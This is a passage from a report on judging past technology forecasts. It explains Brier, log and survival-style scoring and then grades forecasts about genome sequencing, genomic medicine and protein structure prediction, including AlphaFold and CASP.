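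The possible verdicts are right, wrong, disputed, untested (because a condition failed) and open. A near miss counts as wrong, and the ratio shows how near it was. The outcome column states whether the milestone concerns capability or deployment. A technology that has reached only one of these milestones needs a separate row for each. The verdicts and ratios are original to this report unless the text credits someone else.

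### Hit rate, Brier score and log score

The hit rate is the number of right forecasts divided by the total number of right and wrong forecasts. It needs no probabilities, so reviewers can use it on almost any past forecast. But it ignores degrees of confidence. A skeptic who gave a technology a 40 percent chance and one who gave it no chance both count as having said no.

When forecasters did give probabilities, two other scores use them. Let *p* be the probability the forecaster gave the event, and let *o* be 1 if it happened and 0 if it did not.

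Brier score = average of (*p* − *o*)²

Log score = average of [*o* log *p* + (1 − *o*) log(1 − *p*)]

The logarithms are natural. A perfect forecaster gets zero on both the Brier score and the log score. As forecasts get worse, the Brier score rises toward 1 and the log score falls below zero without limit. Both are proper scores, meaning that forecasters get their best expected score by stating the probabilities they believe. Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025) note in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* that the hit rate gives no such incentive, and they advise reporting several scores together because each has faults.

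Suppose a skeptic gives each of ten technical goals a 2 percent chance of being reached, and an enthusiast gives each a 50 percent chance. Engineers then reach two of the ten.

| | Skeptic (2% each) | Enthusiast (50% each) |
|---|---|---|
| Brier, each goal reached | 0.9604 | 0.25 |
| Brier, each goal not reached | 0.0004 | 0.25 |
| **Brier score (lower is better)** | **0.192** | **0.250** |
| Log, each goal reached | −3.91 | −0.69 |
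| Log, each goal not reached | −0.02 | −0.69 |
| **Log score (higher is better)** | **−0.80** | **−0.69** |

The skeptic wins on the Brier score and loses on the log score. On both, the skeptic does slightly better than the enthusiast on each of the eight failures and much worse on each of the two successes. The Brier score limits the penalty for any forecast to 1, even a confident and wrong one. The skeptic's Brier penalty is 0.71 higher than the enthusiast's on each success and 0.25 lower on each failure, so the eight failures more than make up for the two successes. The skeptic's log penalty is 3.22 higher on each success and only 0.67 lower on each failure, so the failures don't make up for the successes.

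The Brier score depends on the difference between the forecast and the actual frequency, which was 20 percent. The skeptic was off by 18 percentage points and the enthusiast by 30. The log score is more sensitive to ratios when probabilities are small, and the skeptic's 2 percent was ten times too low, while the enthusiast's 50 percent was two and a half times too high. Someone who gave every goal 20 percent would have had a Brier score of 0.16 and a log score of −0.50, both better than the skeptic's and the enthusiast's.

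Statisticians disagree about which score to prefer. In *The problem with the Brier score*, Jewson (2004) shows that for an event that happens one time in ten, a forecaster who always says 0 percent gets a better Brier score than one who always says 25 percent, even though the first has ruled out something that does happen. Jewson called the 0 percent forecast a disaster and wanted meteorologists to stop using the Brier score. *Ranking earthquake forecasts using proper scoring rules* (2021), however, suggests that the Brier score may suit situations in which overconfidence is less dangerous.

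The choice between the Brier score and the log score is clearer when the forecasts will guide decisions. One official may start preparing for a new technology when its chance passes 2 percent, while another waits until 50 percent. *Every pooling rule has its world* (2026) shows that the Brier score weights all such thresholds equally, while the log score gives more weight to those near 0 and 1. A breakthrough that would change a great deal is worth preparing for even at low odds, which favors the log score. Paleka and colleagues use an example with 50 rare events and 50 coin flips to show how the Brier score can undervalue foresight about rare events. A forecaster who predicts the rare events perfectly but knows nothing about the coin flips gets a Brier score of about 0.125. Another who knows nothing special about the rare events but has a moderate edge on the coin flips gets a better score,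 about 0.1.

The log score has a serious weakness of its own, however. If a forecaster gives an event no chance and it happens, the score is minus infinity. MacKay (2025), in *Who has the best probabilities?*, recalls statisticians' advice never to give a probability of exactly 0 or 1, but skeptics who wrote "impossible" were not following it. Researchers often avoid this problem by setting a minimum probability. *Proper Scoring Rules for Agentic Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) treats every probability below one in a million as one in a million. *AlphaBet* (2026) considers a minimum of one in a thousand within the score itself and proves that the score is then no longer proper, because a forecaster who believes the chance is smaller than that does better by reporting zero.

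The minimum probability can decide the result for old forecasts. If the skeptic in the example had called all ten goals impossible, the log score would be −2.76 with a minimum of one in a million and −1.38 with one in a thousand. If the reviewer instead used 8 percent, the average reading of "almost impossible," the score would be −0.57, and the skeptic would beat the enthusiast. The forecasts and outcomes are the same in all three cases, so a log score calculated from words mostly measures how the reviewer converted those words into probabilities.

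Luck matters a lot in samples this small. The two scores rank the skeptic and the enthusiast differently only if between 17 and 26 percent of the goals succeed, which with ten goals means exactly two. If engineers had reached one goal, the skeptic would have won on both scores, and if they had reached three, the enthusiast would have. So a single disputed verdict could change the winner. Even if each goal had an independent 20 percent chance of success, engineers would reach at most one of the ten about 38 percent of the time.

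Goals in the same field are not independent either. Several may depend on one discovery or one budget, so a forecaster who guesses right about that gets credit for all of them. Ten forecasts about fusion reactors may amount to only two or three independent tests. Paleka and colleagues describe how a contestant can exploit this by betting on one election result and answering every related question as if it were certain.

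### Scoring a forecast of when

The scores above treat a technology that arrives a year after the deadline the same as one that never arrives. A forecaster who gives a probability for every possible date deserves a finer measure. Two quantities are enough to calculate one:

- *f*(*t*), the density, is roughly the probability per year that the forecaster gave to arrival at time *t*.
- *S*(*T*) is the probability that the forecaster gave to the event not having happened by time *T*.

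If the event happened at time *t*, the score is log *f*(*t*). If it had not happened by time *T*, when the reviewer checked, the score is log *S*(*T*). A higher score is better in both cases.

Medical statisticians face the same problem when some patients are still alive at the end of a trial. *Survival Regression with Proper Scoring Rules and Monotonic Neural Networks* (Rindt, Hu and colleagues, 2021) proved that this score is proper and that several popular alternatives are not. Under one of them, if the trial stops on a fixed date, a forecaster can improve the score by claiming the event is certain to happen by that date. *Proper Scoring Rules for Right-Censored Survival Data* (Jonkers, Van Wallendael and colleagues, 2026) gives a general remedy. The reviewer cuts the forecast off at the date observation stopped, groups all later dates into a single outcome, "not yet," and scores the result.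 Applied to the log score, this gives the formula above.

Suppose that an enthusiast expects a technology with a median wait of 10 years and a skeptic with a median wait of 50. Suppose too that each thinks the chance of arrival stays constant from year to year for as long as the technology has not arrived. That makes the wait exponential, and for a median of *m* years:

*S*(*t*) = 2^(−*t*/*m*)

*f*(*t*) = (0.693 ÷ *m*) × 2^(−*t*/*m*)

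| | Enthusiast (median 10 years) | Skeptic (median 50 years) |
|---|---|---|
| Arrival in year 20: density | 0.017 | 0.011 |
| Arrival in year 20: log score | −4.06 | −4.56 |
| No arrival by year 30: probability | 0.125 | 0.66 |
| No arrival by year 30: log score | −2.08 | −0.42 |

Arrival in year 20 favors the enthusiast, even though that is twice the enthusiast's median, because the skeptic spread the probability so thinly over the following century that little of it fell on year 20. The two densities are equal at about 29 years, so arrival favors the skeptic only if it comes later than that.

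Until the technology arrives, the skeptic leads, however early the reviewer checks. At the end of year 19, the skeptic would be ahead by about 1.05. If the technology then arrived in year 20, the enthusiast would finish ahead by 0.50. A skeptic's lead on a technology that hasn't arrived is therefore real evidence, but the arrival alone can reverse that lead.

The proof that the score is proper assumes that observation stops at a time independent of when the event happens. Reviews of technology forecasts often break this assumption, because people tend to look up old forecasts just after a breakthrough, when the enthusiasts look their best, or just after a famous deadline has passed without result. Choosing the checking date in advance avoids this problem.

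The larger difficulty is that forecasters rarely supply a whole curve. In *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, Adamczewski (2024) examined a survey in which each researcher gave three points, such as the years by which an event was 10, 50 and 90 percent likely. Earlier analysts had fitted a curve that could pass through only two of the three. One respondent gave a 90 percent chance within 150 years, but the fitted curve gave 99.98 percent. The analysts had minimized squared errors, which count a gap of 0.05 the same at 50 percent as at 99 percent. Adamczewski recommends fitting with the log version, or using a flexible curve that passes through all three points.

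The wording of the question also affected the answers. Researchers asked for the probability of an event by a given year implied later dates than those asked for the year at which it would reach a given probability. Part of the gap between a skeptic and an enthusiast may therefore come from differences in how they were asked. Most historical forecasters gave one date and no probabilities, so the evidence doesn't support a more detailed measure for them than the arrival ratio.

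### True but uninformative

A "no earlier than" forecast is hard to score this way. Read literally, it gives zero density to every year before its date, so scoring an earlier arrival would mean taking the logarithm of zero. *When Are Scoring Rules Proper?* (2022) requires the forecast density to be positive everywhere for this reason. Few forecasters mean their words that literally, but they seldom say how likely they think an earlier arrival is.

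Such a forecast can come true and still be a poor one. If a technology arrives in 2100, "not before 2030" and "not before 2090" will both be right, but the first would have left listeners expecting it far too soon. In 2018, for example, Brooks wrote that people would not use previously landed cargo on Mars before 2032 or found a permanent colony there before 2036. He now considers both dates "wildly optimistic," yet expects to mark both forecasts as "not wrong" when the years come, because he framed them as "no earlier than." He also forecast that electric cars would not reach 30 percent of American car sales before 2027. The share was below 8.5 percent in 2025, so he was right about the limit but may have been far too hopeful about how soon sales would reach 30 percent.

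The value of these forecasts depends on what other people were predicting. Brooks said his Mars dates were very pessimistic compared with those of SpaceX's chief executive, so a reader choosing between the two in 2018 would have learned something from Brooks. But a forecast of "not in the next ten years" adds nothing if nobody expects the technology for fifty. A reviewer should therefore note whether anyone had seriously proposed an earlier date, and compare the skeptic's hit rate with that of someone who says "not yet" about everything.

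A forecaster can make a stronger claim by giving a latest date as well as an earliest one. Brooks predicted that suborbital tourist flights would take off more than once a week by 2026, but not before 2022. He was right about the earliest date, but his prediction for the latest date is failing. Virgin Galactic has not flown since June 2024, and Blue Origin announced a two-year pause in January 2026. If Brooks had given only the earliest date, his prediction would have counted as a success.

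### Forecasts that are still open

Many reviewers drop unresolved forecasts. This can badly distort the score, because which forecasts remain depends on which outcomes could have occurred by now.

Suppose that in 2000 an enthusiast predicted that ten technologies would each arrive by the end of 2050, and a skeptic predicted that none would. By 2026 three have arrived. Only those three cases can be scored, so the enthusiast has a perfect hit rate and the skeptic has a hit rate of zero, even though the other seven technologies may never arrive. Before the deadline, only a technology's arrival can settle a case, so every case settled by 2026 counts in the enthusiast's favor.

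Different dates would reverse the advantage. If the skeptic had said "not before 2020" about ten technologies that have still not arrived, the skeptic would have ten successes. The enthusiast's ten forecasts for 2050 would not count yet, although some may come true.

Paleka and colleagues found the same fault in tests of AI forecasters. Someone asked in 2021 whether Queen Elizabeth would live to be 100. She would not have turned 100 until 2026, so in 2025 the answer could be known only if it was no. A researcher who put the question in a 2025 test because its answer was known would have revealed that answer. At least 3.8 percent of the questions in one published set had been settled early in this way. Paleka and colleagues recommend keeping only questions for which a reviewer could have confirmed any of the possible answers by the time the test is made.

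The hit rate should therefore count a forecast only after its date has passed. A forecast that a technology will arrive by 2050 can be judged "right" in 2026, but it should stay out of the hit rate until 2050, because similar forecasts that fail can't be judged wrong before then. Open forecasts stay in the table with their minimum arrival ratios. If the forecasters gave full curves, a reviewer can also score the open cases with log *S*(*T*), which gives each side more credit the more strongly it expected the wait.

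Waiting for the date also prevents early verdicts. Brooks originally counted a "no earlier than" forecast as accurate once all the earlier years had passed without the event. In mid-2026 he had already marked six such forecasts for 2027 or 2028 as correct, including one that no robot able to help elderly people with several physical tasks would be in use before 2028. He gives good reasons for each and is probably right, but until the dates pass these verdicts are still forecasts, and he is improving his own record by making them.

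## Genome sequencing and genomic medicine

The planners of the Human Genome Project published a completion date and a cost before they began, so their forecast is easy to score. They aimed to read the order of the roughly 3 billion chemical letters, or bases, in human DNA. When the project officially started in October 1990, they expected to finish in 2005 for $3 billion. According to the National Human Genome Research Institute (NHGRI), the American agency that funded much of the work, they finished in 2003 for about $2.7 billion. The arrival ratio is 0.87 (13 years instead of 15).

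The $2.7 billion covers American spending on everything from mapping to ethics research. NHGRI estimates that the first sequence alone cost between $500 million and $1 billion. The 2003 sequence had gaps, which a later consortium filled in 2021, according to Labiotech's *The past, present, and future of genome sequencing*. But during the project, a "finished" sequence meant one that covered more than 95 percent of the genome with 99.99 percent accuracy. The planners had allowed for gaps, so their forecast counts as right.

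### What the opponents of 1990 objected to

Early in 1990 Martin Rechsteiner, a professor at the University of Utah, organized a letter-writing campaign to stop funding for the Human Genome Project. Utz, in *The Human Genome Project is simply a bad idea*, counts 55 writers at 33 American institutions, all of whom objected to the cost. Rechsteiner called the project "mediocre science, terrible science policy." Mary Sue Coleman, a biochemist, expected the sequencing to be uncreative work that would not advance young scientists' careers. Janet Stavnezer wrote that about 95 percent of the genome was junk "as far as we can tell." The Nobel laureate Christian Anfinsen wanted to begin with the parts of the genome related to disease. None of the six writers Utz describes argued that the sequencing would fail.

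These claims are about worth and have no date or threshold, so they can't count toward a hit rate. Stavnezer has since called the project "most important and wonderful."

Collins, McKusick and Jegalian recall in *Implications of the Genome Project for Medical Science* that many thought the project technologically impractical in the late 1980s, and that in 1990 there was very little reason to be confident it would be finished by 2005. But they don't name any of the doubters or give an alternative completion date.

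### Kurzweil's story about the 1 percent

Ray Kurzweil uses the Human Genome Project to argue that people underestimate exponential growth. *The smartest (or the nuttiest) futurist on earth* (O'Keefe, 2007) reports his account that critics called the goal impossible when 1 percent of the work was done after seven years, and that seven yearly doublings then brought it to 100 percent on schedule. Kurzweil (2006) had instead said that mainstream scientists predicted at the start that the work would take at least a hundred years, and that skeptics were still scoffing ten years later, when 2 percent was done. But in 2000, ten years after the project started, the sequencers announced a draft covering about 90 percent of the genome. Kurzweil names no critic in either version.

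The figure of 1 percent after seven years may be roughly right. Robert Waterston, who directed a major sequencing center, later put the figure at about 10 percent for 1998 (Russo, *Stepping Up Mouse Sequencing*). But a low figure halfway through the project was part of the plan. Collins (1999) explained in *Medical and Societal Consequences of the Human Genome Project* that before 1996 the sequencing goals mostly concerned other organisms, such as yeast, while researchers mapped the human genome and improved their tools. Pilot sequencing of human DNA began only in the mid-1990s, according to *Contemplating the End of the Beginning*.

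| Date | Share of the human sequence |
|---|---|
| 1998 | About 10% |
| March 1999 | 15%, finished or nearly so |
| June 2000 | About 90%, as a draft |
| 2003 | Finished |

The share then grew faster than one doubling a year. It rose sixfold in the 15 months to June 2000, doubling about every six months, although part of the increase came from accepting draft-quality sequence. Waterston credited new machines and competition from a private company. Kurzweil is right that most of the output came near the end. He is also right that anyone who extended the early pace in a straight line would have been badly wrong, though it is less clear that anyone prominent did so.

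Halfway through the project, the main public criticism was that it was too slow. In May 1998 the geneticist Craig Venter and the instrument maker Perkin-Elmer announced a company, later called Celera, that would substantially complete the sequence in three years for about a tenth of the price. Congress held a hearing on what this meant for the public project, and one witness was Maynard Olson, a University of Washington geneticist who had helped plan it. He thought the public scientists could finish by 2005 but doubted that their schedule "could be much accelerated," because they would run short of trained people. They finished two years early, for an arrival ratio of 0.7, though it is debatable whether two years out of seven counts as "much."

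### Olson's 100,000 gaps

Olson was skeptical of Celera's method. The public project divided the genome into large pieces, mapped where each belonged, and then broke each piece into fragments short enough to sequence. Celera planned to use whole-genome shotgun sequencing, which skips the mapping, breaks up the whole genome at once and has computers fit tens of millions of fragments together. This is difficult with the human genome because it is full of repeats, and a fragment from a repeat may fit in thousands of places.

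In testimony on 17 June 1998, included in the U.S. House Committee on Science's *The Human Genome Project* (1998), Olson predicted "catastrophic problems" when Celera tried to assemble its fragments, and over 100,000 "serious" gaps in the result. He defined a serious gap as one that left scientists unsure even how to orient and align the stretches of sequence around it. Few skeptics in any field have given a number and a definition and ruled out a specific method. Olson also said he was putting his reputation as a forecaster on the line.

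Phil Green was also skeptical. According to *Random Shotgun Fire* (Goodman, 1998), he estimated that Celera's unbroken stretches of sequence would average only 40,000 to 50,000 bases, and that many small ones would have no known position.

In April 2000, Venter told Congress that Olson had been wrong (Venter, 2000, *Prepared Statement of J. Craig Venter, Ph.D*). He cited the fruit fly genome, which Celera and its collaborators had just published. His claim was premature, because the fly's genome is about one twenty-fifth the size of the human genome, and Celera had not yet put its fragments of the human genome in order.

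Celera published its human sequence in February 2001. In *The Sequence of the Human Genome*, Venter and colleagues described two assemblies, one with about 116,000 gaps and the other with about 102,000. These counts do not vindicate Olson, because they cover gaps inside "scaffolds," groups of stretches whose order and direction Celera knew, and by his definition such gaps were not serious. Celera worked out the order and direction by reading both ends of many longer fragments. When one end of a fragment fell in one stretch and the other end in another, the pair showed how the two stretches fitted together.

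The breaks between scaffolds could be serious, and the second assembly had about 119,000 scaffolds, so a literal count would still exceed 100,000. But most of those scaffolds were tiny, and the paper reported that more than 90 percent of the genome lay in scaffolds at least 100,000 bases long. The assembly was therefore not the kind of catastrophe Olson used his number to describe.

Still, the 2001 paper was a poor test of the method, because both assemblies included data from the public project. In 2002 three of that project's leaders, Waterston, Eric Lander and John Sulston, argued that Celera had cut up the public sequence so regularly that a computer could simply put it back together. They did not claim the method could never work. According to Maher, in *Public-Private Genome Debate Resurfaces*, Celera's scientists replied that the critics' simulations were flawed, and Green accused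 Celera of retreating from an explicit claim.

Two later assemblies settle most of this. In December 2002 the public mouse project published a draft made by the whole-genome shotgun method. NIH's *Near-Term Technology Development for Genome Sequencing* (2004) reports that the draft had 225,000 unbroken stretches. Paired ends linked these into larger blocks, of which 7,418 were at least 2,000 bases long. The draft therefore had more than 200,000 gaps, but few were serious in Olson's sense. Half of the sequence lay in unbroken stretches shorter than 24,800 bases, so Green was right to expect short pieces and was even slightly optimistic about their length.

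In 2004 Istrail and colleagues published a human assembly that Celera had made in 2001 from its own data alone. Its order and orientation agreed with the nearly complete public sequence for 97 percent of the genome. In 1998 Celera had planned to collect about twice as much data as it used.

Olson's forecast about gaps was therefore wrong. He was right, however, that Celera's sequence would not meet scientists' long-term needs, since researchers adopted the public sequence as their standard reference. Celera's forecast of a substantially complete sequence in three years is harder to judge, because the company published on time but produced a draft that relied partly on the public project's data.

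### The $1,000 genome

In February 2004, sequencing a human-sized genome cost between $10 million and $50 million. NIH, the American government's medical research agency, invited proposals for cheaper methods. It suggested that a $100,000 genome might be possible within five years and that a 10,000-fold reduction, to about $1,000, might take as long as ten. It expected existing technology to bring the cost no lower than about $5 million, so these forecasts depended on inventions that did not yet work.

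They did work. The table shows what sequencing cost at the centers that NHGRI funded.

| Date | Cost per genome |
|---|---|
| 2001 | About $95 million |
| 2006 | About $14 million |
| 2009 | Below $100,000 |
| September 2010 | Below $40,000 |
| Late 2015 | Below $1,500 |
| Mid-2019 | Just above $1,000 |
| 2022 | About $500 |

The first and last figures come from DataHub's *Genome Sequencing Costs*, the 2010 figure from Technology Networks, and the 2019 figure from a reader's comment on *Progress review genome sequencing June 2019* (2019). The steepest fall in cost began in January 2008, when the sequencing centers switched to machines that read huge numbers of short fragments at once.

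NIH's five-year forecast was right to within a few months. Whether its ten-year forecast was right depends on what counts as a $1,000 genome. The sequencing company Illumina announced one in January 2014, exactly on time, but the NHGRI centers took about five years longer. NIH had also wanted the $1,000 to cover assembling a genome from scratch. Since 2008 the centers' figures have been for an easier task, comparing a person's DNA with the existing reference by computer. The figures also leave out, as NHGRI notes, the cost of interpreting the results, which has to be done before they are useful to a patient.

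The cost of sequencing a genome has kept falling. In 2022 Illumina said its new machines would cut it from about $600 to $200, according to Genetic Literacy Project's *This genome sequencing machine can decode a person's genetic code* (2022). Labiotech credits the Chinese company MGI with getting it below $100 in 2023.

### The medical promises

The medical forecasts came from many of the same people and did much worse. On 26 June 2000, when the two teams announced their drafts, Clinton (2000) said in *Remarks on the Completion of the First Survey of the Human Genome* that genome science would revolutionize the treatment of "most, if not all, human diseases." He expected doctors to become increasingly able to cure Alzheimer's, Parkinson's, diabetes and cancer by attacking their genetic roots. He gave no dates for these medical advances, but his one dated forecast, a virtually error-free sequence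 in less than three years, came true.

In his 1999 lecture, Francis Collins, who led the public project, was more specific and imagined a visit to the doctor in 2010. John, a healthy 23-year-old with high cholesterol, takes 15 genetic tests and gets the results in a week. He learns that his lifetime risk of coronary artery disease is 70 percent, and his doctor prescribes preventive drugs chosen to suit his genes. Several of the genes in Collins's example were hypothetical. The Office of Genomics and Disease Prevention, part of the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, called the scenario optimistic in a published response, noting that there was little investment in the kind of study that could supply the necessary data.

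Collins also listed six predictions for 2010, which he graded himself in *Has the revolution arrived?* (2010). He found that all had come true, with caveats. Most were cautious. He expected, for example, that predictive tests would be available for a dozen conditions and that access to genetic medicine would remain unequal. In the same article he conceded that the project had "not yet directly affected the health care of most individuals." Researchers had found many DNA variants linked to common diseases, but together these explained only a small part of the inherited risk, so a test like John's could not predict much. Collins's medical forecasts therefore look good if judged only by the list and bad if judged only by the story about John.

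In *Implications of the Human Genome Project for Medical Science*, Collins and McKusick (2001) expected genetic prediction of disease and drug response to reach the medical mainstream "in the next decade or so." In 2000, Collins predicted a "complete transformation" of therapeutic medicine in perhaps 15 or 20 years, as quoted in the Center for Genetics and Society's *Why Sequencing the Human Genome Failed to Produce Big Breakthroughs in Disease*. Collins, McKusick and Jegalian thought it likely that every tumor would undergo precise molecular fingerprinting by 2020.

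By 2010 even Venter thought there was "still some way to go" before sequencing had a significant effect on health, as Scientific American's *Where's my genome sequence?* reported. *The great DNA letdown* (Duncan, 2010) noted that American regulators had approved 25 novel drugs in 2009, down from 53 in 1996. That is weak evidence against genomics, because drugs take many years to develop. In *A genome story*, Collins now hoped for a growing list of health benefits over the next one or two decades, "or however long it takes." *Precision medicine's rosy predictions haven't come true* (Joyner and Paneth, 2019) concluded that the forecasts in Collins's 1999 lecture had failed.

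Genomic medicine has made better but uneven progress as of 2026. Doctors use sequencing to diagnose children with rare diseases, and oncologists test many advanced tumors to choose drugs. Regulators approved the first gene-editing treatment for sickle cell disease in 2023, and in 2025 doctors in Philadelphia treated a baby with an editing therapy designed for the baby's own mutation. Most of these successes involve cancer or diseases caused by a single gene. Doctors still can't cure Alzheimer's, Parkinson's or most diabetes by targeting their genetic causes, and they would probably treat a real 23-year-old with high cholesterol on the basis of blood tests and family history.

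Even when the genetics is simple, developing a treatment can take decades. Collins and others found the cystic fibrosis gene in 1989, but a drug combination that helps most patients reached the American market only in 2019. Cheaper sequencing shortens the search for a gene much more than the development and testing of a drug.

The table leaves out the 1990 letters and Clinton's undated promises. Four of its five medical forecasts were wrong, but Collins made or shared in all five, so they are not independent tests of how accurate enthusiasts are in general.

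| Forecaster | Date | Claim | Outcome | Arrival ratio | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Project planners | 1990 | Human sequence in 15 years | Finished in 2003 (capability) | 0.87 | Right |
| Olson | 1998 | Public schedule can't be "much accelerated" from 2005 | Finished in 2003 (capability) | 0.7 | Disputed |
| Olson | 1998 | Celera's method will leave over 100,000 serious gaps | Method put nearly all of the sequence in order (capability) | None | Wrong |
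| Olson | 1998 | Celera's sequence won't meet long-term needs | Public sequence became the reference (deployment) | None | Right |
| Venter and Perkin-Elmer | 1998 | Substantially complete sequence in 3 years | Draft in 2001, using some public data (capability) | 1.0 | Disputed |
| Clinton | 2000 | Virtually error-free sequence in under 3 years | Finished in 2003 (capability) | 1.0 | Right |
| NIH | 2004 | $100,000 genome in 5 years | 2009 (capability) | 1.0 | Right |
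| NIH | 2004 | $1,000 genome in 10 years | 2014 to 2019, using a reference (capability) | 1.0 to 1.5 | Disputed |
| Collins | 1999 | Genetic risk profiles guide ordinary prevention by 2010 | Not routine by 2026 (deployment) | Above 2.4 | Wrong, too early |
| Collins | About 2000 | Predictive tests for a dozen conditions by 2010 | Available by 2010 (capability) | 1.0 or less | Right |
| Collins | 2000 | Therapeutic medicine transformed in 15 to 20 years | Only in some diseases by 2026 (deployment) | Above 1.4 | Wrong, too early |
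| Collins and colleagues | About 2000 | Molecular fingerprint of every tumor by 2020 | Many advanced tumors, not all, by 2026 (deployment) | Above 1.2 | Wrong, too early |
| Collins and McKusick | 2001 | Genetic prediction in mainstream medicine in about 10 years | Not for most common diseases by 2026 (deployment) | Above 2.4 | Wrong, too early |

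## Protein structure prediction

A genome gives the order of the amino acids in a protein but doesn't directly show the protein's shape. The chain of amino acids folds up, some chains within milliseconds, and the folded shape largely determines what the protein does. Biologists can find the shape by experiment, for example by firing X-rays at a crystal of the protein, but a single structure can take years. Structure prediction means computing the shape from the sequence. Christian Anfinsen, who later opposed the genome project, argued when he accepted the 1972 Nobel Prize in Chemistry that the sequence should in theory fully determine the shape.

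### A blind contest every two years

This field has an unusually clear record, because since 1994 researchers have tested their methods in a contest called CASP (Critical Assessment of Structure Prediction). Kryshtafovych, Schwede and colleagues describe the procedure in *Critical Assessment of Methods of Protein Structure Prediction (CASP)* (2021). Every two years the organizers collect proteins whose structures experimenters have just solved or are about to solve, and send out only the sequences. Teams usually have three weeks to return their models, and automatic servers have 72 hours. Independent assessors then compare the models with the experimental structures, without knowing who made which model.

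The main measure is GDT_TS, which runs from 0 to 100. According to *Implications of AlphaFold2 for crystallographic phasing by molecular replacement*, it is the average of the percentages of the chain's central carbon atoms that lie within 1, 2, 4 and 8 ångströms of their true positions. (An ångström is a ten-billionth of a meter, and an atom is one or a few ångströms wide.) A model with 50, 70, 90 and 100 percent of those atoms within these distances would score 77.5. A random model scores 20 to 30, and one that scores above 50 usually has the right overall shape. John Moult, who co-founded CASP, considers a score of about 90 competitive with experiment.

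The hardest targets, which CASP calls "free modeling," have no detectable relative among the known structures. *Critical assessment of methods of protein structure prediction* (Moult, Fidelis and colleagues, 2007) found the best models of these targets impressive for some smaller proteins, but gains between rounds were often modest. Mohammed AlQuraishi, a Harvard biologist who builds prediction methods, later described progress in the ten years before 2012 as basically flat.

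Progress resumed when researchers learned to infer more about a protein's structure from its evolution. If two amino acids touch in the folded protein, a mutation in one often goes with a compensating mutation in the other, so comparing related proteins can show which pairs touch. Early methods also picked up false pairs, because when A touches B and B touches C, A and C seem to be linked too. Better statistics removed many of these errors. *Critical assessment of methods of protein structure prediction (CASP)* (Moult, Fidelis and colleagues, 2018) reported that the precision of the best contact predictions rose from 27 percent in 2014 to 47 percent in 2016. Half of the 32 hard targets longer than 100 amino acids now had a model scoring above 50, a result that had almost never been achieved before.

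| Round | Best models from any team, hard targets | Best single team, hard targets |
|---|---|---|
| 2006 to 2014 | | Below 50 |
| 2016 | 52.9 | About 40 |
| 2018 | 65.7 | About 58 (AlphaFold) |
| 2020 | About 85 | 87.0 (AlphaFold 2) |

The middle column comes from CASP's summary. The team scores for 2016 and 2018 are approximate averages quoted in *Thoughts on AlphaFold @ Casp13* (automatic-ally, 2018), and the 2020 score is a median from DeepMind's *AlphaFold* (2020), so small differences between rows mean little.

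### What AlphaFold 2 changed

DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, first entered the CASP contest in 2018. Its program predicted the distances between pairs of amino acids, rather than just whether they touched, then adjusted the chain to fit them. DeepMind won, but its method was close to what academic groups were already developing. Kryshtafovych, Schwede and colleagues (2019), in *Critical Assessment of Methods of Protein Structure Prediction (CASP)*, concluded that the new methods could essentially find the overall fold of a single protein if enough related sequences were available, although the details were often wrong.

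AlphaFold 2 got most of the details right. Earlier programs first reduced the related sequences to summary statistics, whereas AlphaFold 2 worked from the sequences themselves and learned which ones to give weight to. It then predicted the position of every atom directly, so DeepMind could train the whole system on the accuracy of the final structure, using about 170,000 known structures. It also estimated its own error at each point in the chain.

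AlphaFold 2's median score across all targets in 2020 was 92.4. Kryshtafovych and colleagues counted about two-thirds of its predictions for the 96 targets as competitive with experiment, and another team scored higher on only four. Some of the remaining disagreement may have come from errors in the experiments. For one of the lowest-scoring targets, the best models fitted the raw laboratory data better than the published structure did. One assessor, Andrei Lupas, used AlphaFold 2's model to solve a structure that his group had been stuck on for almost a decade, which is good evidence that the program did not depend on having the answer in its training data.

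The organizers declared the problem solved for single proteins. Researchers soon adopted the system widely, and by July 2022 DeepMind had released predicted structures for nearly every catalogued protein. DeepMind's Demis Hassabis and John Jumper shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry with David Baker, who designs proteins.

### Where were the skeptics?

It is hard to find a prominent researcher who forecast before 2018 that accurate prediction would not arrive by a particular year. The abstract of *The protein folding problem: when will it be solved?*, a 2007 review by Ken Dill and colleagues, describes progress but gives no year. Some researchers were openly optimistic. In 2005 Yang Zhang and Jeffrey Skolnick argued, also without giving a date, that the structures already known were in principle enough to solve the problem for small proteins, given a good enough way to match sequences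 to them.

The strongest-looking argument against a solution came from computer science. In 1993 Ron Unger and John Moult proved that finding the lowest-energy shape of a chain is NP-hard in a simplified model of folding. This means that no method can efficiently solve every case in the model unless P = NP, which most computer scientists doubt. The proof does not rule out predicting the shapes of large proteins, because a method could work for real proteins without solving every possible case.

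That conclusion doesn't follow, because the proof is about the worst cases among all possible chains. Natural proteins are a tiny and unusual selection of these. A chain that folded too slowly would be useless to a cell, so evolution has mostly kept chains that fold quickly and reliably. The proof also concerns finding the exact minimum with a guarantee, while biologists can use predictions that are nearly always right to within an ångström or two. Predictors can also use evidence that the proof leaves out, such as the sequences of related proteins and thousands of known structures, and AlphaFold 2 relies on this evidence instead of searching for the lowest energy.

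Unger and Moult took their proof to show only that natural folding can't be a search for the global minimum. The next year Moult helped to found CASP, which suggests he didn't think prediction was hopeless.

An older argument has a similar flaw. In 1969 Cyrus Levinthal estimated that a typical protein could take up 10^300 shapes, far too many to try one by one. He inferred that proteins must fold along particular pathways, and some researchers thought a predictor would have to work out those pathways. Kryshtafovych and colleagues call this reasoning fallacious. The protein's energy falls progressively as it folds, and this guides the chain toward its final shape as a slope guides a ball to the bottom of a valley.

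The CASP organizers made the clearest skeptical claim. In 2008 they added a category for refining rough models, assuming, as they recalled in 2021, that data-based methods would hit a limit and that only physics, or something like it, could reach atomic accuracy. By 2021 they judged that assumption incorrect. AlphaFold 2 finished with a physics-based cleanup, but this mostly removed small clashes between atoms and hardly affected the score. Anyone who shared the organizers' assumption and saw how slowly physical simulation was progressing would have expected a long wait for atomic accuracy.

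The 2020 result therefore contradicted a default expectation more than it contradicted any recorded forecast. The structural biologist Venki Ramakrishnan said that it had come "decades before many people in the field would have predicted." He may well be right, but his colleagues seldom wrote such predictions down, and the specialist who did give dates was not that pessimistic.

### What an insider expected, and what the trend implied

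After the 2018 contest, AlQuraishi estimated in *AlphaFold @ CASP13* that AlphaFold's gain was about 1.8 times the recent average. He wrote that if progress continued at this faster rate, the average score on hard targets might reach about 85 in four years, and people could then call the problem solved for a protein's overall shape. But he saw no real reason to believe the trend would continue without new ideas. He also suspected that people had left the meeting a little too optimistic, since "a DeepMind joins the field for the first time only once."

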